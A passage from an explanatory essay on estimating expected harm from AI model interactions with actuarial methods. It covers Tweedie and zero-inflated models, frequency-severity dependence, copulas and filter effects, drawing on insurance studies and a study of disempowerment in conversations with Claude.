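A second extension adds another source of zeros, as Lambert did for counts of manufacturing defects. Zhou, Qian and Yang (2018), in *Tweedie Gradient Boosting for Extremely Unbalanced Zero-inflated Data*, proposed a zero-inflated Tweedie model for insurance data with an extreme share of zeros. With ω for the probability of belonging to a group that never has a loss,

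P(Y = 0) = ω + (1 − ω) exp{−μ^(2−p) / [φ(2 − p)]}

E[Y] = (1 − ω)μ

Gu writes that ordinary Tweedie models can perform badly when more than about 90% of the values are zero, because the extra zeros inflate the estimate of φ, which makes the estimated means less accurate. The extension helps when there are more zeros than you would expect from the positive totals. A high share of zeros alone doesn't show that a log needs it, since a Poisson distribution with a frequency of 0.0001 already produces 99.99% zeros.

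Zhou and colleagues use the same ω and φ for every policy. A constant ω would not fix the problem in the three-topic example because, when harm is rare, it lowers incidence by about the same factor in every topic. Gu lets μ, φ and ω all depend on covariates. If only μ and ω varied, with p and φ at their earlier values, the model could match both the incidence and the mean severity for medication, but it would do so by treating each harmful interaction as five or six events averaging about 180, when the log has a single event of about 1,000. Letting φ vary as well avoids this mismatch.

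Gu tested the method on simulated data and on 10,296 car insurance records, and reports that it performed better than the earlier models. Only 61% of the records had no claims, so Gu followed Zhou and colleagues and dropped a random 85% of those with claims, which raised the share of zeros to about 91%. This creates surplus zeros without changing the distribution of positive totals, much as the zero-inflated model assumes, so the test favours the method. The share of zeros is also still far below the 99.94% in the invented log.

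Both methods use boosted trees, which Yang and colleagues had earlier applied to the ordinary Tweedie model. A linear equation for log μ cannot represent a risk that falls and then rises with a driver's age unless the analyst adds terms for it. Boosting finds such patterns automatically:

1. Start by predicting the overall mean for everyone.
2. For each record, calculate μ^(1−p)(y − μ), which shows how far and in which direction the prediction should move.
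3. Fit a small decision tree to these values, and use it to divide the records into groups.
4. In each group, find the change in log μ that most reduces the deviance, and apply a fraction of it.
5. Repeat from step 2, usually many times.

A tree-based Tweedie model can capture complicated interactions between covariates, but it improves only the estimate of μ. If φ is constant, predicted frequency and severity still have to rise and fall together, however flexible the trees are. Trees can also overfit when harm is rare. A tree that isolated the two medication harms in a group of 50 questions would predict an expected harm of 40 for similar questions, which is 2,000 times the average for the topic.

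### Tweedie against separate Poisson and gamma models

Delong and colleagues argue for modeling claim frequency and severity separately. They simulated claims for 250,000 policies using driver and vehicle characteristics from Swedish motorcycle insurance, with frequency and severity depending on different covariates. They then compared each method's estimated means with the true means, which averaged 340 per policy.

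| Type of model | Typical error, separate models | Typical error, Tweedie |
|---|---|---|
| Generalized linear models | 58.3 | 80.5 |
| Neural networks | 190.3 | 225.5 |

The errors are root mean squared errors. The Tweedie model had its own dispersion equation, so its disadvantage did not come from the shared-direction restriction. In the GLM comparison, it had 33 parameters, compared with 22 for the separate models, and the extra 11 mostly fitted noise. Tweedie neural networks were also slower to fit, because the researchers had to train a new network for each candidate value of p.

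This evidence is weaker than it appears in the table, because the simulated claims came from separate Poisson and gamma models and the GLMs also had the correct covariates. Delong and colleagues also analysed real claims from the 62,036 motorcycle policies, but only to check whether a gamma distribution fit the claim sizes, which it did reasonably well. They did not compare the two methods on real data.

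Boucher and Coulibaly compared a Tweedie model with separate models of claim frequency and severity, and the Tweedie model predicted held-out claims better. They used more than two million annual insurance contracts from Ontario, with a claim frequency of about 2% and a mean claim of about $7,500. They fitted the models to 75% of policies and tested them on the rest, keeping all of a policy's contracts in the same set. They scored the models by negative log-likelihood, where lower is better. Without information on past claims, the separate models scored 95,982 and the Tweedie model 95,221. With a bonus-malus scale, which raises premiums after a claim and lowers them after a year without one, the scores were 95,852 and 95,097.

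This Tweedie model also had covariates for dispersion, so the result does not support the simpler version with a constant φ. The advantage also can't come from a better-shaped distribution, since both methods combine Poisson counts with gamma sizes. The researchers used an automatic procedure to select covariates for each model, which probably explains part of the gap. When they gave the Tweedie model the covariates selected for the separate models, its bonus-malus score worsened to 95,260, still well ahead of the separate models' 95,852.

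Expected harm is a mean, and a model with a better likelihood does not always estimate the mean better. Boucher and Coulibaly also compared predicted and observed costs for six groups of customers. The table shows each group's average cost in the test set as a multiple of the overall average, with predictions from the bonus-malus models.

| Customer group | Observed | Separate models | Tweedie |
|---|---|---|---|
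| 0–1 past contracts | 1.434 | 1.408 | 1.399 |
| 2–3 past contracts | 1.047 | 1.102 | 1.099 |
| 4–5 past contracts | 0.861 | 0.851 | 0.853 |
| 6 or more, no claims | 0.641 | 0.649 | 0.668 |
| 6 or more, one claim | 1.013 | 0.999 | 1.020 |
| 6 or more, several claims | 1.613 | 1.669 | 1.668 |

The Tweedie model was closer in four groups, by no more than 0.007, and the separate models were closer in the other two, by 0.009 and 0.019. The two approaches performed similarly on this measure, but for some individual contracts one predicted a premium about twice the other's.

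The choice between separate models and a single Tweedie model should depend mainly on what the harm log records. If it has a score for each event, separate models are easier to check and can use a short list of covariates for severity. They can also let the spread of event sizes differ between topics, which a Tweedie model with a single p cannot do. If the log has only totals per user or month, a Tweedie model is a sensible way to estimate expected harm. However, the frequency and severity it implies come from its assumptions, so these two estimates should not guide decisions until someone has counted the events in at least a sample of the totals.

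Predicted totals need checking too. Boucher and Coulibaly found that some ways of weighting contracts of different lengths made their Tweedie model overestimate total losses, and that a small gap remained even with the weights they recommend. Multiplying every prediction by the ratio of observed to predicted harm removes the gap. This adjustment is minor when the sizes of the logged harms follow a gamma distribution, but with heavier tails the ratio may depend on one or two extreme cases.

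## What the independence assumption requires and when it fails

A Tweedie model assumes that, among users with the same covariates, the number of harmful events is independent of their severity. Insurers usually assume the same when they fit frequency and severity separately. In *Regression for Copula-linked Compound Distributions with Applications in Modeling Aggregate Insurance Claims*, Shi and Zhao (2019) state that this assumption requires the number of claims not to depend on their sizes. It also requires that, given the number of claims, the sizes are independent of one another and have the same distribution whether a policyholder has one claim or five.

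Estimating expected harm rarely requires all of this. The requirement depends on what the analyst does with the two estimates.

| Task | What has to hold |
|---|---|
| Multiplying incidence by mean severity for the same interactions | Only that the mean is finite |
| Fitting the two models separately | No shared coefficients and no linked user effects |
| Multiplying averages over different populations | Zero covariance between incidence and severity |
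| Reusing an old severity estimate after adding a filter or changing the model | The change does not alter severity among the remaining harmful cases |
| Estimating the spread of total harm | A correct model of how frequency and severity depend on each other |

### Multiplying and fitting the two parts

Multiplying π(x) by m(x) gives expected harm without assuming that incidence and severity are independent, because m(x) is the mean score of only the interactions that did harm. Independence is also hard to define for a single interaction. The score is zero whenever no harm occurs, so it always depends on whether harm occurs, and a harmless interaction has no severity to compare with that of the harmful ones.

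Fitting the models separately works only if the likelihood splits into two sums, and unrecorded differences between users can prevent the split. Suppose each user has a hidden trait u, such as a tendency to act on advice without checking it, that raises both the probability and the size of harm. The analyst cannot observe u, so the likelihood of one user's record averages over its possible values:

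L = ∫ [incidence terms given u] × [severity terms given u] × f(u) du

The average of a product is not generally the product of the averages, so maximising the incidence and severity parts of the likelihood separately no longer maximises the full likelihood. The likelihood still splits into these two parts if each has its own user effect and the two effects are independent.

Ignoring a shared trait does not bias the overall average. Users with a high u supply many of the harmful records, but expected harm depends on the severity of the harm that happened, which is what the severity model describes. However, the model would overstate how badly a typical user would be harmed, and it would not predict that a user with several harmful interactions is likely to have worse ones in future.

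### Averages over different populations

Suppose experts correctly estimate the mean severity of the two topics in the invented log as 2 and 10. An analyst who averages these by share of traffic gets 2.8. Multiplying 2.8 by the overall incidence gives an expected harm of 0.00165 instead of 0.00518, the same error as when the incidence model left out topic.

Every number in this calculation is correct, but the weights are wrong. If E stands for an average over all interactions, the expected harm is

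E[πm] = E[π] E[m] + Cov(π, m)

0.00518 = 0.00059 × 2.8 + 0.00353

The covariance is positive because harm is both more common and more severe in personal advice. Weighting the experts' figures by each topic's share of harmful cases (90 and 500 out of 590) gives a mean severity of 8.78 and makes the covariance term unnecessary. The mean severity of the harmful records in a log can therefore be multiplied directly by incidence, but a mean over topics cannot.

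If the severities were swapped, with 10 for technical questions and 2 for personal advice, the covariance would be negative. Expected harm would be 0.0019, but the product of the traffic-weighted averages would be 0.0054, almost three times as high.

The size of the error depends on how much both quantities vary. Dividing the equation by E[π] E[m] gives

true expected harm / product of averages = 1 + r × CV_π × CV_m

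where r is the correlation between incidence and severity across interactions, and each CV is a standard deviation divided by its mean. In the log, r is 1 because there are only two topics, and the CVs are 2.49 and 0.86, so the ratio is 3.1. A correlation cannot exceed 1, so if both CVs were 0.5, the true value could differ from the product by at most 25% of the product. An analyst who has only a rough idea of these CVs can therefore still put a limit on the error.

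Test sets often cause the same problem. If a developer measures severity on a set with equal numbers of harmful answers about each topic, the mean is 6 and the estimate of expected harm is 32% too low.

### Severity after a filter or a new model

After adding a filter, a developer can often count the remaining harmful cases before reviewers have scored their severity. Multiplying the new incidence by the old mean severity then gives a sound estimate of expected harm if the filter blocks mild and severe cases at the same rate.

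Suppose that 400 of the 500 harmful personal-advice interactions score 1 and the other 100 score 46, which keeps the mean at 10. The table shows the effect of three filters.

| Cases the filter blocks | Harmful cases left | Estimate with the old severity | True expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 80% of mild and 80% of severe | 100 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| All 400 mild | 100 | 0.010 | 0.046 |
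| 80 of the severe | 420 | 0.042 | 0.013 |

A filter that blocks only the mild cases appears to reduce harm by 80% but reduces it by only 8%. Such a filter is easy to build by accident. For example, a list of forbidden words will catch insults but miss a long conversation that slowly confirms a delusion. A filter that blocks most of the severe cases reduces harm by 74% but appears to reduce it by only 16%.

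The covariance again gives the correction. If s is the probability that a harmful interaction gets past the filter, and Y is its score, then among the interactions that were harmful before the change

new mean severity = m + Cov(s, Y) / E[s]

For the filter that blocks only mild cases, this is 10 + 7.2/0.2 = 46.

Insurers face a version of this problem when a policy has a deductible, because they may never hear about losses too small to claim. Shi and Zhao show how to estimate the full distribution from the claims above the deductible. Their method assumes that the deductible does not change how often losses occur or how large they are. A filter on an AI model could easily violate that assumption, since a user may rephrase a blocked request until it gets through. But the developer, unlike the insurer, can record the blocked interactions and have reviewers score a sample of them, so it does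 not have to infer what the filter removed.

A new model can also change severity, as OpenAI's safe-completion training did for malicious prompts.

### The spread of total harm

A developer that pays refunds for an agent's mistakes needs to know how far a month's total could exceed the monthly average. Dependence affects that excess even when every average is right.

Suppose the developer has 10,000 users. In a typical month, 90% have no harmful events, 8% have one and 2% have four, which makes 1,600 events. Half the events score 5 and half score 15, so the average total is 16,000. Which users have the severe events affects the spread but not this average.

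| Users who have the severe events | Average total | Standard deviation of the total | Chance of a total above 17,600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pattern | 16,000 | 644 | 0.7% |
| Those with four events | 16,000 | 845 | 3% |
| Those with one event | 16,000 | 484 | 0.05% |

For one user with N events of size Y and a total of S, the variance has two terms:

Var(S) = E[N × Var(Y | N)] + Var(N × E[Y | N])

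The second term grows when severe events fall on users who have many events, because the totals of the worst-affected users rise, whereas severe events among users with only one make the totals more alike. If severity does not depend on the number of events, the formula reduces to E[N] Var(Y) + Var(N) E[Y]², which an analyst can calculate from separate models of incidence and severity.

These figures also assume that users are independent of one another. A defect that reached all users in the same month could widen the spread far more than any link between frequency and severity for an individual user.

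### Pooling events from users who have many

In the same example, if the 200 users with four events have an average severity of 15 and the other 800 harmed users have an average of 5, the mean severity is 7 over harmed users but 10 over events. The mean over events is higher because it counts each user with four events four times.

Blier-Wong (2026), in *Severity estimation in dependent collective risk models*, works out what this means for insurers, who usually pool the claims from all policies and fit a severity distribution to them. He proves that, as the number of policies grows, the pooled claims follow the distribution

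F_pooled(y) = Σ [n P(N = n) / E[N]] × F(y | N = n), summed over n ≥ 1

The weight in square brackets is the share of all claims that come from policies with n claims. If severity does not depend on n, F(y | N = n) is the same for every n, and the pooled claims follow the severity distribution in the model. Otherwise, the two distributions differ, and more data will not remove the difference.

Blier-Wong simulated a million policies averaging half a claim each. Severity had a mean of 100 and was moderately higher on policies with more claims (a rank correlation of 0.24). An analyst who pooled the claims would overestimate mean severity by about 25%.

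Most of that error arises because the mean of 100 covers every policy in the model, including the hypothetical claims of policies that had none, and it has little to do with policies that have many claims. Blier-Wong's formulas give the following means.

| Claims on the policy | Share of policies | Mean severity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.7% | 86 (hypothetical) |
| 1 | 30.3% | 119 |
| 2 | 7.6% | 132 |
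| 3 or more | 1.4% | 135 |

Leaving out the policies without claims raises the mean from 100 to 122, and counting each remaining policy once per claim raises it only to 124. So about 22 of the 24 points come from excluding harms that never happened, which is correct when estimating expected harm. The mean of 100, which includes those hypothetical harms, matters when a change could harm people who have not been harmed so far, for example when a developer opens an agent to a new group of users.

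The pooled mean also gives the right total because the number of events cancels, as the 590 harmful cases did in the invented log.

In the simulation, multiplying half a claim per policy by the pooled mean claim of 124 gives 62, the true expected loss per policy. Multiplying by the model's mean severity of 100 instead gives 50, about 20% too low. Blier-Wong's method recovers the mean of 100 by fitting the counts and the pooled claims together. In further simulations with 10,000 policies, this method and ordinary pooling both had a median error of 0.42% for the total. He therefore warns that a correct total doesn't validate the severity model, which may still be badly wrong about the tail.

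Pooling also causes a separate problem with standard errors, because claims on the same policy tend to be similar. Blier-Wong compared standard errors that treated each claim as independent with ones that treated each policy as a unit. For the parameter linking frequency to severity, the first were 7% too small when policies averaged two claims and 28% too small when they averaged ten. With an average of ten claims, nominal 95% intervals that treated claims as independent contained the true value only about 84% of the time. This is another reason to resample a harm log by user.

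### Adding the number of events to the severity model

The simplest way to allow for dependence is to use the number of events as a covariate for severity. Garrido, Genest and Schulz (2015), in *Generalized linear models for dependent frequency and severity of insurance claims*, derive what this does to the expected total. Suppose a user's number of harmful events follows a Poisson distribution with mean ν, and the mean severity for a user with n events is μe^(θn). A positive θ means that users with more events have worse ones. The expected total is

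E[S] = Σ n × μe^(θn) × e^(−ν) νⁿ/n!

Taking νμe^θ outside the sum leaves

E[S] = νμe^θ × e^(−ν) × Σ (νe^θ)^(n−1) / (n−1)!, summed over n ≥ 1

The sum is the series for exp(νe^θ), so

E[S] = νμ × exp[ν(e^θ − 1) + θ]

With θ = 0, this is the ordinary product νμ. The exponential is the correction for dependence.

If harm is rare, ν(e^θ − 1) is close to zero and the correction is approximately e^θ. This factor remains because μ is the severity that the equation extrapolates to a user with no events. Multiplying μ by e^θ gives the mean severity for a user with exactly one event, so expected harm is approximately frequency times the mean severity of single events, with no further adjustment for dependence.

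Dependence matters more as events become more common. With θ = −0.14, multiplying the average number of events per user by the average severity among users with exactly one event overstates the expected total by about 0.1% when users average 0.01 events, 7% when they average 0.5 and 30% when they average two.

Garrido and colleagues obtained that value of θ from collision claims at a large Canadian car insurer between 2003 and 2005.

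| Claims in the year | Policy records | Average claim (Canadian dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 780,982 | – |
| 1 | 18,584 | 4,757 |
| 2 | 301 | 4,121 |
| 3 | 10 | 3,600 |

Each additional claim on a policy is associated with an average claim size about 13% lower. The estimate of θ was more than 3.5 standard errors below zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Yet allowing for dependence changed the expected loss by only 0.1% on average, and by less than 2% for any policy, because policies with several claims are rare.

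The method applies to totals per user or per period. In a log with at most one score per interaction, every harmful interaction has a count of one, so θ cannot be estimated.

### Copulas and linked user effects

A copula is a function that joins two separate distributions into a joint one. It works on percentiles, so the analyst can choose any distribution for frequency and any for severity, and then specify how high values of one go with high values of the other:

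P(N ≤ n, Y ≤ y) = C(F_N(n), F_Y(y))

Independence corresponds to C(u, v) = uv. Blier-Wong's simulation uses the form

C(u, v) = uv[1 + θ(1 − u)(1 − v)]

with θ = 0.72. For two continuous quantities, the probability that both fall below their medians would then be 29.5%, compared with 25% under independence.

Krämer, Brechmann and colleagues (2012), in *Total loss estimation using copula-based regression models*, fitted copulas to 7,663 groups of German car insurance policies. They found moderate positive dependence between the number of claims and their average size, with a Kendall's tau of 0.27. (Kendall's tau is 1 if two rankings agree perfectly, 0 if there is no association and −1 if they are opposite.) Assuming independence lowered their estimate of total loss by 6.6%.

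This is consistent with the result that frequency times pooled severity gives the right total, because the two calculations use different weights. Krämer and colleagues model one average claim size per policy group and don't give more weight to groups with more claims. Their independence model therefore multiplies the average number of claims by an unweighted average of the groups' average claim sizes, which leaves out the covariance between claim number and size. Weighting each group's average by its number of claims, as Garrido and colleagues do, should remove most of the gap without a copula.

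A copula can be worth using to estimate the spread of losses. Shi and Zhao studied property insurance for local governments in Wisconsin, using data on 2,080 policy-years and 1,381 claims. They found negative dependence, with a copula parameter of about −0.3 on a scale from −1 to 1. They then estimated three high thresholds for the portfolio's total loss.

| Chance of exceeding the threshold in a year | Increase in the threshold when the model includes dependence |
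|---|---|
| 10% | 5% |
| 5% | 9% |
| 1% | 19% |

The direction is surprising because negative dependence on its own should make extreme totals less likely, as it did in Shi and Zhao's own simulations. The likely explanation is that fitting the copula also changed the estimated severity distribution. Ignoring dependence can therefore distort the estimated tail, but the sign of the dependence alone doesn't predict the direction of the distortion.

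Dependence may also differ between people. In *Joint Distributional Copula Regression for Insurance Claim Frequency and Severity via Boosting*, So and Zhang (2026) let the copula parameter vary with covariates such as driving behaviour. Their estimates of Kendall's tau ranged from −0.157 for some policyholders to 0.72 for others, and their model predicted held-out data better than separate models did. The data were synthetic, though designed to resemble a Canadian insurer's records, so the range is not evidence about real drivers. The result still shows that a single overall correlation can hide opposite patterns in different groups.

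Linked user effects represent dependence through a hidden trait. In their simplest form, the same u appears in both equations:

log[π / (1 − π)] = b₀ + b₁x + u

log m = g₀ + g₁x + λu

If λ is positive, users who are harmed more often are also harmed more severely. If λ is zero, the trait affects only incidence. Estimating λ requires several interactions per user and a reasonable number of users who were harmed more than once.

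Including user effects in a model can change the estimated relationship between frequency and severity. In Singapore car insurance records from 1994 to 1998, average claim size varied significantly with the number of claims, but the sign of the relationship reversed once the model included separate frequency and severity effects for each policyholder. This is probably because a model without those effects mixes comparisons between policyholders with comparisons between good and bad years for the same policyholder. The same reversal could occur in a harm log if vulnerable users had more frequent and more severe incidents, but the months when a user had the most incidents contained mostly minor ones.

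Copulas and linked effects both describe how severe harmless cases would have been if they had caused harm, which cannot be observed in any log. In a log with one score per interaction, the estimated dependence between incidence and severity would come almost entirely from the assumed shapes of the distributions, so the ordinary product of the two is safer.

### Whether frequent harm is milder

Blier-Wong writes that claim frequency and severity are typically negatively dependent. The Canadian and Wisconsin data fit this pattern, but the German data do not. Garrido and colleagues explain the Canadian result by noting that drivers with several collisions a year are usually in minor ones. They also give an example of positive dependence, since sewer backups and floods are both frequent and expensive in some neighbourhoods. Shi and Zhao add that one region may have many modest storms and another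 a few devastating ones, and they treat the sign of the dependence as an empirical question.

Types of online abuse seem to follow the negative pattern, since insults are far more common than credible threats. This doesn't show that the users who receive the most abuse also receive the mildest abuse. A developer who wants to know which users are most at risk needs to compare the frequency and severity of abuse across users.

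For AI models, even the comparison between types depends on the severity scale. The table uses Anthropic's rates for three types of disempowerment potential in conversations with Claude.

| Potential for | Incidence, any level | Mean severity with weights 1, 2, 3 | Mean severity with weights 1, 10, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action distortion | 3.0% | 1.30 | 4.2 |
| Reality distortion | 2.2% | 1.26 | 6.2 |
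| Value judgment distortion | 2.0% | 1.29 | 5.6 |

Action distortion is the most common of the three. Its average severity is slightly higher than that of the other two if the severity levels are weighted 1, 2 and 3, but clearly lower if they are weighted 1, 10 and 100. The sign of the association between incidence and severity therefore depends partly on the chosen weights.

The closest evidence on users comes from the same study of Claude. Sharma and colleagues found that interactions with amplifying factors, such as user vulnerability, had more disempowerment potential, and that a higher share of those with such potential led to actual disempowerment. Both measures mostly rose with each increase in a factor's level. About one in 300 interactions showed signs of severe vulnerability.

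People who are more exposed to harmful conversations also seem more likely to be affected by them, which suggests positive dependence between exposure and actualization. An analyst who took the share of actualized cases from users who were not vulnerable and applied it to everyone would underestimate actual harm. However, exposure and actualization both help determine whether harm occurs, so the finding concerns incidence, not severity. The same AI model rated both vulnerability and harm potential from the same transcripts. A user who sounded distressed could have raised both ratings, which would make the association look stronger than it is.

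It would be unwise to assume that incidence and severity in a harm log have a positive or a negative dependence. Insurance provides good evidence that such dependence exists and varies, but its causes there, such as driving habits and storms, do not carry over to conversations with an AI model.

### Tests an analyst can run

The easiest check is to multiply overall incidence by the traffic-weighted mean of the groups' severities and compare the result with the plain average harm. The difference is the covariance of incidence and severity across groups, which was 0.00353 in the invented log. Groups with no harmful cases have no observed severity, so the analyst has to merge them with similar groups first.

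An analyst with a log of users can compare mean severity among users with one event, two events, and so on. The comparison should exclude users without events. When Garrido and colleagues recorded an average claim of zero for every policy without claims, the correlation between claim count and average claim size was 0.68, but among policies with claims it was −0.02. The zeros create the positive correlation, because a policy without claims has the lowest possible value on both measures. Even the −0.02 is not very informative, since 98% of the policies with claims had exactly one.

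Adding the event count to a gamma model for severity gives a formal test of whether θ is zero. The precision of the estimate depends on the number of users with repeated harm. When almost all of them have two events, the standard error of θ is roughly the CV of severity divided by the square root of the number of events those users had. The Canadian insurer had about 600 such claims, which gives 0.04 if the CV is 1, close to the reported 0.039. A harm log with 20 users who had two events each and a CV of 3 would give 0.47. Severity would then have to differ by a factor of about 2.5 between users with one event and users with two for the test to be likely to detect the difference. With so little data, a non-significant result provides almost no evidence about independence, so it is better to report the interval for θ.

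A likelihood-ratio test compares a copula model with its special case, the independence model. The statistic is twice the difference in log-likelihood, and if the copula adds one parameter, values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level. Shi and Zhao obtained about 71. To choose between copulas, Krämer and colleagues use Vuong's test, which checks whether one copula's advantage in log-likelihood is consistent across observations. The choice can matter, since their estimate of Kendall's tau fell from 0.27 to 0.16 with a different copula. For small samples, Blier-Wong recommends simulating data from the independence model and counting how often the test statistic is at least as large as the observed one. Resampling real users would not work here, because the resamples would contain any dependence present in the log.

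No statistical test on an old log can show whether severity will stay the same after a change. If the change is a filter, reviewers should score random samples of the blocked and the remaining harmful interactions without knowing which are which. If the blocked ones are clearly milder or more severe, the old mean severity no longer applies. If the change is a new model, reviewers should score a new sample of its harmful answers, even a small one. Fifty scored cases with a coefficient of variation of 1 give a standard error of 14% of the mean, whereas the old mean severity was wrong by a factor of 4.6 in the filter example.

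To check the spread of total harm, the analyst can compare the standard deviation implied by the separate models with the one in the log. In the example with 10,000 users, the separate models imply a standard deviation of 6.4 per user. If the users with four events had the severe ones, the log would show about 8.5. The analyst can also compare totals from week to week to find defects that affect many users at once, which a comparison between users in the same week would miss.
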